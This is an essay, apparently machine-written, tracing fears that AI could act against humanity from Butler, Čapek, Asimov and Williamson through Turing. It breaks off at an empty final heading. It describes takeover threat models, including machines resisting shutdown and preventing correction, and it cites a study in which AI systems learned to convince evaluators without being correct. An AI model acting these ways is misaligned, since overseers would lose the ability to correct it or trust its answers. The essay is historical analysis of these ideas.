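# Concern that AI could act against humanity before the rationalist movement, from Butler, Turing and Wiener to today

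## What the concern is, and what counts as coming before the rationalists

The concern that artificial intelligence (AI) could act against humanity is that people will build machines at least as capable as themselves, lose the ability to correct them, and be harmed as a result, perhaps to the point of extinction. Some critics say the rationalist movement, an online community that took shape after 2000, invented this fear. Defenders of the concern answer that founders of computing voiced it half a century earlier, usually naming the British mathematician Alan Turing and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener.

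The defenders' answer has reached official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that worry about losing control of AI has deep historical roots, and credits Turing, Wiener and Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces the worry back further, to the English writer Samuel Butler in 1863 and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. Critch is not neutral, since he helped found a rationalist training centre in 2012. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* makes the same argument for general readers, with Wiener as the alarmist.

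The concern that AI could act against humanity combines several claims, and a writer can accept some of them while rejecting others. "Before" also has several meanings, so a quotation from 1951 cannot settle whether the concern came before the rationalists.

### Six claims

People who fear AI today usually hold all of the following:

1. Machines may surpass people in general intelligence.
2. Such machines may escape correction or take control.
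3. The cause can be a wrong goal, without any malice.
4. Machines that improve themselves could make the change fast.
5. The result could be human extinction.
6. People should work on the problem now.

General AI means a machine able to do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. Bengio and colleagues set the bar higher, at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Early writers spoke of "machine intelligence" or "thinking machines". A superintelligence is a machine far better than any person at nearly all intellectual work. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They also quote Good, who in 1965 had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any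 man however clever". The two definitions are nearly the same, so a new term does not always mark a new idea. A machine that beats people only at arithmetic or chess is neither a general AI nor a superintelligence, even if it alarmed people who watched it.

Takeover means that machines come to decide human affairs, with or without a revolt, and people can no longer reverse it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people who oversee them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on machines for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. The distinction matters for old texts because an author who feared that people would grow dependent on machines had not necessarily imagined a machine that resists being switched off.

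A misspecified objective is a goal given to a machine that differs from what its makers want, so the machine does harm by pursuing it well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Bengio and colleagues give a laboratory case, in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Neither case requires a machine that hates anyone, unlike the familiar story of the resentful robot. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse, such as somebody using AI to design a pathogen, as a separate route to catastrophe. Critics and defenders are not arguing about who thought of misuse first.

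Researchers now seek to remedy wrong goals through alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what the people it serves want. Even definitions of alignment leave open who those people are. Bengio and colleagues allow for developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

The claim that AI would take over quickly is a separate one, since a takeover could also take centuries. Good used "intelligence explosion" to mean machines designing better machines, with each generation speeding up the next. A person can expect this and look forward to it. Burden and colleagues cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted runaway progress in 2045 and is confident that people can keep human-level AI under control.

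An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, dates Bostrom's introduction of the term to 2002. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving the term for extinction, which they observe is what people who argue about AI mostly mean. The choice of definition affects how early the concern can be dated, because an author who imagined people surviving as servants of machines described an existential risk in the broad sense but not extinction.

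The idea of extinction is fairly recent. Moynihan argues that ancient writers told of destroyed worlds but assumed that whatever nature lost would eventually return. The earliest speculation he lists about humanity permanently destroying itself is by the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, in 1844. In 1863, the year of Butler's first piece on machines, William King proposed that fossil bones from the Neander valley belonged to an extinct human species. A Victorian author could therefore mean extinction literally, which a sixteenth-century author could hardly have done.

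The call to work on the problem does not follow from the other five claims. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but concluded that humanity had little choice but to keep developing them, because a more capable culture is more likely to survive plagues and asteroids. The passage appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas by the then head of the rationalists' main research institute.

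Present-day authors join the claims into one argument, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct step by step. People find it hard to specify what they want a machine to do. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to keep running, gather resources and protect that goal from change (the instrumental convergence thesis). Self-improvement may quickly take the machine past human intelligence. Its makers then notice that it is doing something they never intended and try to shut it down or change its goal. It resists, and by now it can anticipate whatever they try. An author in 1950 could have held one or two of these steps without connecting them, so when the whole argument first appeared is a separate question from when each part did.

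### The rationalist movement and its neighbours

The rationalist movement formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; *History of AI Risk Thought*, a short history by pedrochaves from within the movement, gives the month as July. The blog Overcoming Bias followed in 2006. From then until 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a series of essays on evidence, probability and common errors of thought. In February 2009 he launched the site LessWrong, which became the community's main meeting place. Rationalists try to form true beliefs and act effectively on them, and one of their main causes is preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence.

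The start of the rationalist movement can be dated to July 2000 at the earliest, when an institute was founded. But an institute is not yet a movement, and if a movement needs a community of readers, this one started between 2006 and 2009. Bostrom's term "existential risk" dates from 2002, between these two starting points.

Transhumanism is older and broader than the rationalist movement. It is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and one can hold it without thinking about AI. The Extropians were a transhumanist group whose mailing list opened in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, hundreds of discussions on the list contained ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, is the effort to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many of its followers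 give to global health or animal welfare, but reducing risks from AI is also one of its causes, and it overlaps heavily with the rationalist movement in people and money.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres group all four with three further currents of thought under the acronym TESCREAL. The grouping may be useful in political criticism, but it blurs the dates. The rationalists did not invent any idea that the Extropians had worked out by 1995, though a critic could fairly reply that such an idea came from a small online circle that included some of the same people. The critic could not say the same of ideas from Turing, who died in 1954, or Wiener, who died in 1964.

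### Four senses of "before"

It is easiest for a defender to show that someone made the claim earlier. One dated sentence is enough, even if a character in a play speaks it, but it has to contain the claim. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes Wiener's 1948 line about "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil" as evidence that he warned of AI before the field had its name. On its own, that line expresses none of the six claims.

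In 1916 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead famously remarked, "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Molinsky's *Quotations in Context* places the remark in an address on logic, where Whitehead had just explained that Aristotle and later logicians came very near to the theory of the logical variable without grasping its precise application. He was warning against crediting people with a discovery they had only come close to, and the warning also applies to early remarks about machines.

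It takes more proof to show that someone before the rationalists believed AI could act against humanity. The author must have meant the idea as a forecast or a warning about the real world, not just as satire or a plot. Letters help establish this, as does repeating the idea to different audiences.

Citations, correspondence and recollections can show whether the later movement learned the concern from the earlier writers, but resemblance alone cannot. Muehlhauser told a reader that the search for his timeline had turned up no good idea he had not already met elsewhere. But he published the timeline twelve years after the Singularity Institute began, so it is poor evidence of what the movement's founders had read. Still, it is curious that neither Muehlhauser's timeline nor pedrochaves's summary of his work mentions Wiener. The omission proves little, because influence can pass through uncredited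 intermediaries, but it does not support the claim that the movement took the concern directly from Wiener.

Finally, people may have organised around the concern earlier, by founding societies, raising money or paying researchers. Good came close in 1970, when he wrote of the ultraintelligent machine that "an association for considering it should be started", though this was only a proposal.

Much of the dispute comes from mixing these senses. Quotations from Turing and Wiener are evidence of what people said and believed. A critic who complains that the rationalists turned a speculation into a cause is making a claim about organisation, which could be true even if every quotation is genuine.

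### Reading modern ideas into old texts

Historians of political thought have argued over this danger for decades, largely because of Quentin Skinner, a Cambridge scholar who catalogued the errors that readers of old books make. Åsard summarizes these errors in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*. Some historians expect a classic author to have a doctrine on the subject they are studying, and so mistake "scattered or incidental remarks" for one. Some confuse a work's later significance with its author's purpose. Locke may count as a founder of liberalism, for example, but he did not intend to found it. Others infer influence from chance similarities between two texts. Skinner instead asks what an author was doing in writing a passage, whether warning, joking or attacking a convention, and looks for the answer in what contemporaries were writing on the same theme.

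Muehlhauser's entry for 1947 shows how easily the error happens. It concerns *With Folded Hands*, a novelette by Jack Williamson in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of life. Muehlhauser files the story under the "fragility" and "complexity" of human values, terms from papers that he, Yudkowsky and a co-author wrote between 2008 and 2012, and under "perverse instantiation", a term from a then-unpublished book by Bostrom. Williamson did imagine a harmful goal with no malice behind it, and he deserves credit for that idea. But although his plot fits the general thesis that human values are too intricate for a short rule to capture, this does not show that he held it.

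Skinner's position, taken in full, would rule out this whole inquiry. He denies that successive authors contribute to any single idea, and allows only a history of particular people using words for their own ends. That is too strict for claims as narrow as these six. For example, whether Turing expected machines to take control depends on what he wrote and what he meant by it, so the question has an answer even though he never met the word "alignment" in its present sense.

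The timeline's selection of sources is a separate problem. One reader objected that Muehlhauser was creating "a cherry picked set" that left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, and the reader named none. But such criticism did exist. In 1960 Arthur Samuel, who had written a well-known checkers program at IBM, published a rebuttal of Wiener.

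## Machines as humanity's successors in Butler and early fiction, 1863 to 1947

Longer histories of the concern that AI could act against humanity usually start with Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Butler was 27 and farming sheep in New Zealand. He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* two or three years earlier and admired it.

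### The argument of the letter

Butler begins by noting that engineers had got from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, far faster than animals or plants had ever changed. He therefore treats machines as a new kingdom of life. Like animals, machines vary, and some lines die out. He thinks watches may one day drive clocks to extinction. People, rather than natural selection, determine which machines survive, by keeping and improving the ones that serve them.

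People therefore have every reason to make machines more capable, and they keep adding what Butler calls "self-regulating, self-acting power". He expects this power to do for machines what intellect has done for human beings. Meanwhile, more men spend their lives tending machines. People become more dependent on machines every day, and Butler is certain that "in the course of ages" they will find themselves the inferior race, though he leaves the date open.

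Butler expects machines to rule gently. People will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably live better than they do now. Machines will feel no jealousy or greed. They will also need people to fuel and repair them and, above all, to build new ones, so human extinction would harm them. People could lose this protection if machines ever became able to reproduce without human help, and Butler notes that machinery already helps to make machinery.

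After this almost cheerful forecast, Butler abruptly demands "war to the death" against the machines. He wants people to destroy every one of them and go back to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves people are already slaves and content to be so.

Modern retellings tend to keep Butler's call for war on the machines and omit his prediction that they will treat people kindly. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, a newsletter article that sets Butler beside Yudkowsky, summarises his predicted successors as "hostile creatures", but the letter reprinted underneath does not describe them as hostile. Butler claims that machines will surpass people and take control, and he calls for action now, though he wants to abolish the machines rather than make them safe. He does not predict extinction or a sudden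 change, or blame the loss of control on machines having a wrong goal. In his account, people get what they want from each new machine and lose control passively, through the sum of those choices.

### The case and the reply in *Erewhon*

Butler expanded the argument for a London paper in 1865 and gave it its fullest form in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator reaches a country where a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" had persuaded people to abolish machinery. After a civil war, they destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. Three chapters present the treatise as the narrator's translation.

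Its fictional author answers objections that the 1863 letter had left unanswered. He argues that machines show little consciousness now, but molluscs don't show much either, and higher animals still developed. He replies to the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing out that other machines make nearly all of them. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* explains that he compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" and points to plants that need bees to pollinate them and to ant colonies in which only some members reproduce. If those count as reproduction, he reasons, so does making machines in a factory. People keep the process going out of self-interest, spending enormous labour on making machines "breed better and better".

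He also says, "I fear none of the existing machines," but he fears how quickly they are turning into something else. He wants to destroy the most advanced ones while people still can, though they are still harmless. Butler had already demanded destruction in 1863, but here he adds a reason for acting before any harm has occurred.

A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs outside the body. A man digging with a spade, for example, has lengthened his forearm. On this view machines are not a rival species, and better tools make better people. Butler had already tried out the idea in "Lucubratio Ebria", an article in The Press of 29 July 1865. The Erewhonian writer's one worry is that machines will ease the struggle for life so much that the human body degenerates. Taylor and Dorin report this worry as Butler's own, but in the novel it belongs to the machines' defender, and the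 Erewhonians side with his opponent.

### Whether Butler meant it

Some reviewers took the machine chapters for mockery of Darwin, and Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to correct them. The letter appears in the correspondence attached to Jones (1912), *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, an article by Butler's biographer. Butler told Darwin that he had first developed the idea "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", and had put it into the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurdity plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler, no close relation, defended Christianity by arguing from its resemblance to the order of nature. Butler repeated the explanation in the preface to the novel's second edition, where he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" but declined to name the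 book.

Although an apology is not the best evidence of what a man believes, Butler had no obvious motive to deny being afraid of machines. He only needed to assure Darwin that he was not laughing at natural selection, and a sincere warning based on Darwin's theory would have done that at least as well as a joke.

Taylor and Dorin take him more seriously. They describe an author who wrestled with the question for years and came to fear that machines might harm humanity. He did write about it at least four times between 1863 and 1872, but the versions disagree, which makes the repetition weaker evidence for their reading. He argued both that machines are a rival species and that they are human limbs. In his 1901 preface he recalled that the second view had led him to a theory of heredity which he believed "to be quite sound", but he made no such claim for the first.

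The satirical reading therefore has better evidence. Decades before any computer existed, Butler wrote that machines would take over, but his writing is weak evidence that anyone believed it. Readers could still take the idea seriously, as Turing and Wiener later did.

Others picked up the idea sooner. George Eliot wrote a dialogue on self-reproducing machines in 1879, in which the narrator says such ideas are "flying around in the air". E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, published *The Machine Stops* in 1909. His characters live underground, physically feeble, and rely on a worldwide Machine for everything. The danger is the Machine's failure rather than its rule, and they die when its repair system breaks down.

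### Revolt and extermination in *R.U.R.*

Butler's machines hurt nobody, but in Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers made by a factory called Rossum's Universal Robots kill all of humanity except one man. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", which only later came to mean a metal machine. The play's robots are made of artificial flesh, and their designer has left out whatever a worker does not need, including pleasure and the fear of death. They sell for 120 dollars each, and the factory's director, Harry Domin, promises that they will end poverty and leave people free to perfect themselves.

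Ten years later, workers have rioted against the robots, governments have bought them as soldiers, and women have stopped bearing children. Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, explains that nobody halts production because people would stone anyone who tried, since life is easier when robots do the work. Čapek has people come to depend on the robots, much as in Butler, before the robots revolt.

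The rebel leader is Radius, a robot with a larger brain than any human being. Domin's wife Helena has placed him in the library to read. He tells her that he wants no master and says, "I wish to be the master of people." Soon a robots' union issues a manifesto. In David Wyllie's English translation it calls man "the blight of the universe", but Čapek wrote *psanec*, an outlaw, so the robots are condemning humanity more than expressing disgust. In both languages, the union then orders robots to kill the men and the women, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

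The besieged managers argue about the cause. Gall confesses that he secretly made some robots more irritable at the request of Helena, who hoped that robots would not hate people if they were more like them. Busman, the commercial director, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one for every million ordinary robots, which he considers too few to matter. He thinks the managers simply made too many robots, and that a revolt had to come once robots were stronger than people. He adds that the managers had no choice, because demand determined production. The robots later explain that people had armed them, and that they had learned from history books that one must kill and dominate to be like people.

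*R.U.R.* contains three of the six claims: machines surpass people, seize control and bring about extinction. The single survivor, a builder whom the robots spare because he works with his hands, cannot continue the species. The play does not contain the claim about wrong goals. Nobody gives a robot a well-meant order that turns out to do harm. Gall's robots hate people, and Busman explains the revolt by superior force alone. Robot soldiers massacre more than 700,000 people, but their human commanders ordered the massacre. The robots do not improve themselves either. Helena has burned the secret formula, and without it they cannot even make replacements.

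Čapek was serious about industry escaping human control, but it is less clear that he expected artificial workers to do so. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, quotes him telling the London *Saturday Review* that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands", and connects the play with his horror at the weapons of the First World War. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton had joined a public discussion of the play in London, however, Čapek objected to all the attention given to the robots, which were only one of his devices. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes him as being "much more interested in men than in Robots".

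### Machines that design better machines

American magazine fiction soon added the idea that machines could improve themselves. Taylor and Dorin trace this idea to *Automata* (1929) by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, in which machines no longer need human servants and design their own offspring. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), people and intelligent machines live in peace until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a superior machine to fight them, and further rounds of design follow. The invaders wipe out humanity before the last machine in the series defeats them. In Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), a human-like race builds a thinking machine and instructs it to make better versions of itself.

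Campbell published this idea, the core of what Good called an intelligence explosion, some thirty years before Good used the term. The machines in both stories are friendly, and Campbell attached no threat to the idea. In the second story, the machine leaves the planet for its makers' good, because they have grown helpless and begun to worship it.

### Rules and orders that misfire

Campbell later edited the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, where he published two writers who asked what happens when a robot does as it is told. Isaac Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in "Runaround" (March 1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

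The plot depends on a conflict between the second and third laws. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually, so the robot's drive to obey it is weak. The robot is expensive, so the manufacturer has strengthened its drive to protect itself, and there is danger near the selenium pool. At a certain distance the two drives balance, and the robot runs in circles while the men run out of time. It does not know that they are at risk. When one of them walks out into the deadly heat where the robot can see him, the first law overrides the other two and the robot rescues him.

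Every rule in "Runaround" works as its designers intended, but together the rules nearly kill two people. Of the six claims, the story contains only the one about wrong goals. People find the fault and correct it. Asimov had grown tired of stories in which the creature turns on its maker, and thought that engineers would build safeguards into robots as they do into other tools. He invented the laws to argue against the fear of robots, and then based his plots on defects in those laws.

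Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (July 1947) has no happy ending. An inventor named Sledge, appalled by war, builds humanoid machines with a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They are better than people at every job, and they take guarding men from harm literally. They forbid driving, carpentry, sport and anything else that might cause injury. They also count unhappiness as a harm and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. Sledge tries to destroy the central machine that controls them and fails. The humanoids then operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, believing he only imagined inventing them.

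Williamson combines three claims that earlier writers had kept separate: machines surpass people, they take control permanently, and they do so because they carry out a benevolent order too well. They stop their maker from correcting the mistake because that would leave people unguarded. Humanity survives, so the story describes an existential risk only in the broad sense. It includes neither machine self-improvement nor a call for research. Williamson later connected the story with the atomic bomb and the idea that well-intentioned inventions might end in disaster, which suggests that he was worried about technology in general but was not making a forecast about thinking machines.

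### What the stories leave out

None of these writers explains how a machine would learn or reason. Butler relies on an analogy with evolution, Čapek on a secret chemical formula, and Williamson on an invented branch of physics. Asimov gives his robots "positronic" brains with drives of different strengths, but doesn't explain how a robot recognises a human being or works out what would harm one. A reader in 1947 could learn from these works what might go wrong with an intelligent machine, but not whether anyone could build one.

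Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. The machine's brain, as Taylor and Dorin describe it, consists of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turn at the same moment, the band between them tightens, so the machine comes to associate one thing with another. It can also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall supposed that such machines might build others like themselves, with slight variations, and so evolve by natural selection. He was investigating how far physical processes could account for the mind, not warning about machines. The paper was not published until 1994.

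## Turing on machines taking control, 1947 to 1952

Alan Turing began with how to build a thinking machine, a problem the novelists had skipped. In 1936 he had described an abstract device that could carry out any calculation, given suitable instructions. After the war he joined Britain's National Physical Laboratory to design an electronic version, and in 1946 he told the psychiatrist Ross Ashby that modelling the brain interested him more than practical computing. He returned to the idea that machines might rival people every year from 1947 to 1951, but he did not say that they would take control until 1951.

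Newspapers made more alarming predictions about machines than Turing ever did. In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten said in a speech that scientists thought it possible to develop an "electronic brain". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an Oxford University Press blog article, gathers alarmed coverage from the years that followed. Newspapers said that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and one article predicted that humans would die out as "victims of their own brain products".

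### Rivals in intellectual power

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the laboratory's planned computer, partly to answer colleagues. The physicist Douglas Hartree had written to *The Times* that computing machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", and the laboratory's director had publicly endorsed the letter.

Turing agreed that people had so far treated the machines as slaves, but asked whether this always had to be so. He divided the computer's future staff into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it punched cards. In time, he said, the computer would take over the functions of both. The masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", which he called "a very real danger". In this lecture, the computer takes over people's jobs and the danger comes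 from experts who obstruct it, though someone looking for early warnings about AI could misread both points.

Turing first wrote about humanity losing its supremacy in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. The report lists five objections to the idea of intelligent machines. The first is an unwillingness to admit that mankind can have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing thought intellectuals felt this as much as anyone, because they had more to lose. He reported that everyone who admitted the possibility agreed it would be "very disagreeable", and compared it with the possibility of another animal species superseding humanity. The second is the religious objection that building such machines would be "Promethean irreverence".

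Turing dismissed both objections as "purely emotional" and thought that producing the machines would answer them better than any argument. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an outcome can be disagreeable and still happen, and he did not dispute that this one would be disagreeable. But the objection concerns rivalry, not machines ruling anyone.

### The exchange in *The Times* and the paper of 1950

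In 1948 Turing moved to the University of Manchester, where engineers had just built the first working electronic computer that stored its own program. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, the university's professor of neurosurgery, gave a lecture in London against the idea of thinking machines. *The Times* highlighted his argument that no machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and then asked Turing to reply.

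The newspaper printed Turing's remarks on 11 June. He called the existing machine "only a foretaste of what is to come" and saw no reason why machines should not enter every field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He would not rule out machines writing sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair, because a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine.

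Three days later *The Times* published a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) recounts that Trethowan urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He wrote that even materialists would have to guard themselves, like Butler's Erewhonians, "against the possible hostility of the machines". He also wanted people who believed in human freedom to ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions. Turing had spoken only of competition, and Trethowan brought hostile machines into the exchange, apparently to embarrass materialists with the consequences of their view.

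The *British Medical Journal* wrote of Turing's sonnet remark that he probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". So within two weeks of the interview, people were arguing about whether Turing was serious, although this comment was about poetry, not machines taking control. Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm the dispute by suggesting that researchers look for machine thought in mathematics first.

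Turing gave his fullest account of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He replaces the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answers nine objections. The second, which he calls the "heads in the sand" objection, is that the consequences of machines thinking "would be too dreadful", so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think.

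Turing again connects this feeling with intellectuals, who value thinking highly and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He replies that the argument is too insubstantial to need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. The last suggestion is plainly a joke, but consolation is an odd thing to offer people whose fear is groundless, and Turing never says that the consequences would be harmless.

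The paper also compares minds to atomic piles. Most minds answer an idea with, on average, less than one idea of their own, but a few are "super-critical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asks whether a machine could do the same. This comparison resembles Good's later intelligence explosion, but Turing is talking about ideas multiplying in one mind, not about machines designing better machines. He did expect machines to alter their own programs to achieve a purpose more effectively, and thought this possible in the near future. He treated this as a way for a machine to learn, and did not suggest that the improvement would accelerate out of control.

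In the other passage, Turing writes that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He used the point to answer people who said that a machine can do only what its makers know how to order it to do, though someone worried about control might see a hazard in it. He ended the paper hoping that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

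### The broadcast of May 1951

The BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951) on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. In most of the talk, Turing argued that a digital computer could imitate a brain. He reasoned that a computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other calculating machine, because it can be programmed to work out what that machine would do. If a brain is also a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a computer can imitate it too. Turing admitted that this assumption about the brain was open to challenge, that imitating a brain would probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer, and that nobody knew how to write the program.

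Near the end, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments. He said many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they did not like it, and he could see why. A machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said humanity would feel greatly humbled.

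Turning off the power is the only safeguard Turing mentions in any of these texts. Modern authors argue that a capable machine would have reason to stop people from switching it off, but Turing does not consider what the machine would do. He says that people would feel humiliated even if the switch worked, so his point is about human pride. The words "even if we could" leave room for doubt about whether people would keep control, but he doesn't pursue it.

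He then says that the possibility of pigs or rats superseding people poses "a similar danger and humiliation". People ignore that possibility, he says, because pigs and rats have hardly become more intelligent, and they assume that any such change is millions of years away. "But this new danger is much closer," he says. If it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

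Turing said that speakers on this subject usually offered a "grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He declined to offer any. He hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, and expected the results to be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. He did not ask anyone to stop work on thinking machines, and closed by saying that trying to build them would help people find out how they themselves think.

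### A machine with a schoolmaster

Turing described a learning machine and a takeover by machines in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) dates the text to about 1951 and says that Turing presented it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester, whose regular panellists included Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

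Turing argues that an elaborate machine could do well on any fixed set of tests and still fail to convince anyone that it thinks, because it would keep making the same mistakes. To be convincing, he says, it must learn from experience. He imagines a machine without hands or feet that communicates by typewriter and spends most of its time playing chess, Go and perhaps bridge. A schoolmaster educates it without knowing in detail how it works, and a mechanic may keep it running but may not teach it. The rules are meant to prevent cheating, since a teacher who knew the mechanism could choose lessons that built a structure someone had already designed, which Turing compares to hiding a man inside the machine.

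The machine's memory is a chronological list of everything typed to it, everything it has typed, and every move or card it has played. It also keeps what Turing calls "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times they occurred, and another might list patterns of pieces on parts of a Go board. Later the memory could include parts of the machine's own past states, so that the machine would "begin to remember what its thoughts had been".

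Whenever the machine has to choose, it looks up features of its situation in the indexes. It finds what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and chooses accordingly. If past cases support different choices, it can begin with a crude rule, such as taking the option with the most cases in its favour. A well-educated machine might work out a better rule for itself.

This procedure needs some way of marking an outcome as good, so Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine gradually comes to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they have regularly accompanied a press of one key or the other. It might learn to recognise certain angry expressions as so ominous that the schoolmaster no longer needs to "apply the cane".

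Finally, Turing adds a random element. Each machine makes choices using a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s in equal quantities, so its experiences alone do not determine its behaviour. An experimenter can also tamper with the tape, for instance by dictating ten of the choices so that the machine develops well. Each choice has two equally likely outcomes, so an untampered machine has one chance in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) of making the same ten choices. Turing concludes that about one machine in 1,024, or more, would develop as highly as the tampered one. He warns that the figure is inexact, because "degree of development" is subjective and the tampered machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

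Turing had tried something like this. In the 1950 paper he reported teaching a simple machine a few things by punishment and reward, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. In 1952 he said that teaching a machine a simple operation had taken a great deal of intervention, so he had good reason to know how far existing machines were from taking control of anything.

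### The argument for takeover

Turing then asks his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines are possible, and to consider the consequences of building them. He expects opposition from the religious and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thinks the intellectuals are probably mistaken, because they will have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. In Copeland's edition, they will also be "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". The text printed in 1996 lacks this clause, which someone added to the typescript by hand, with a marginal note that it came from Turing's own typescript.

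His next three sentences contain the argument:

1. Once the method of machine thinking has started, it will probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".
2. The machines will not die, and they will be able to sharpen their wits by conversing with each other.
3. People must therefore reckon with machines taking control sooner or later, much as Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

The conclusion requires a further premise, that the more intelligent party ends up in charge. Turing came closest to stating this premise in the 1950 paper, where he wrote that people want to believe Man is necessarily superior to the rest of creation, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". This suggests he thought human command depended on human intelligence. He offered no evidence for that, and intelligent people often work for less intelligent ones.

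Turing gives the machines no motive for taking control. Their pleasure and pain keys give them something like preferences, but he does not ask what a machine trained this way would do once it was cleverer than its teacher. He therefore never claims that a machine might have the wrong goals, although his design contains what he would need to formulate that claim.

Turing does not describe how the machines gain control, except through the reference to *Erewhon*. If he meant the reference literally, he was predicting that people would gradually become dependent on machines, as Butler described, without a revolt. He does not say that anyone will be hurt. The people in his forecast are busy trying to understand what the machines are saying. He proposes no remedy, and the text ends with the sentence about *Erewhon*.

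Turing makes the first two of the six claims, that machines may surpass people and that they may take control. He makes part of the fourth, since he expects machines to overtake people quickly once the method works, but through learning and conversation rather than by redesigning themselves. He does not predict extinction, and he wants people to work on building the machines.

### Joke, satire or warning

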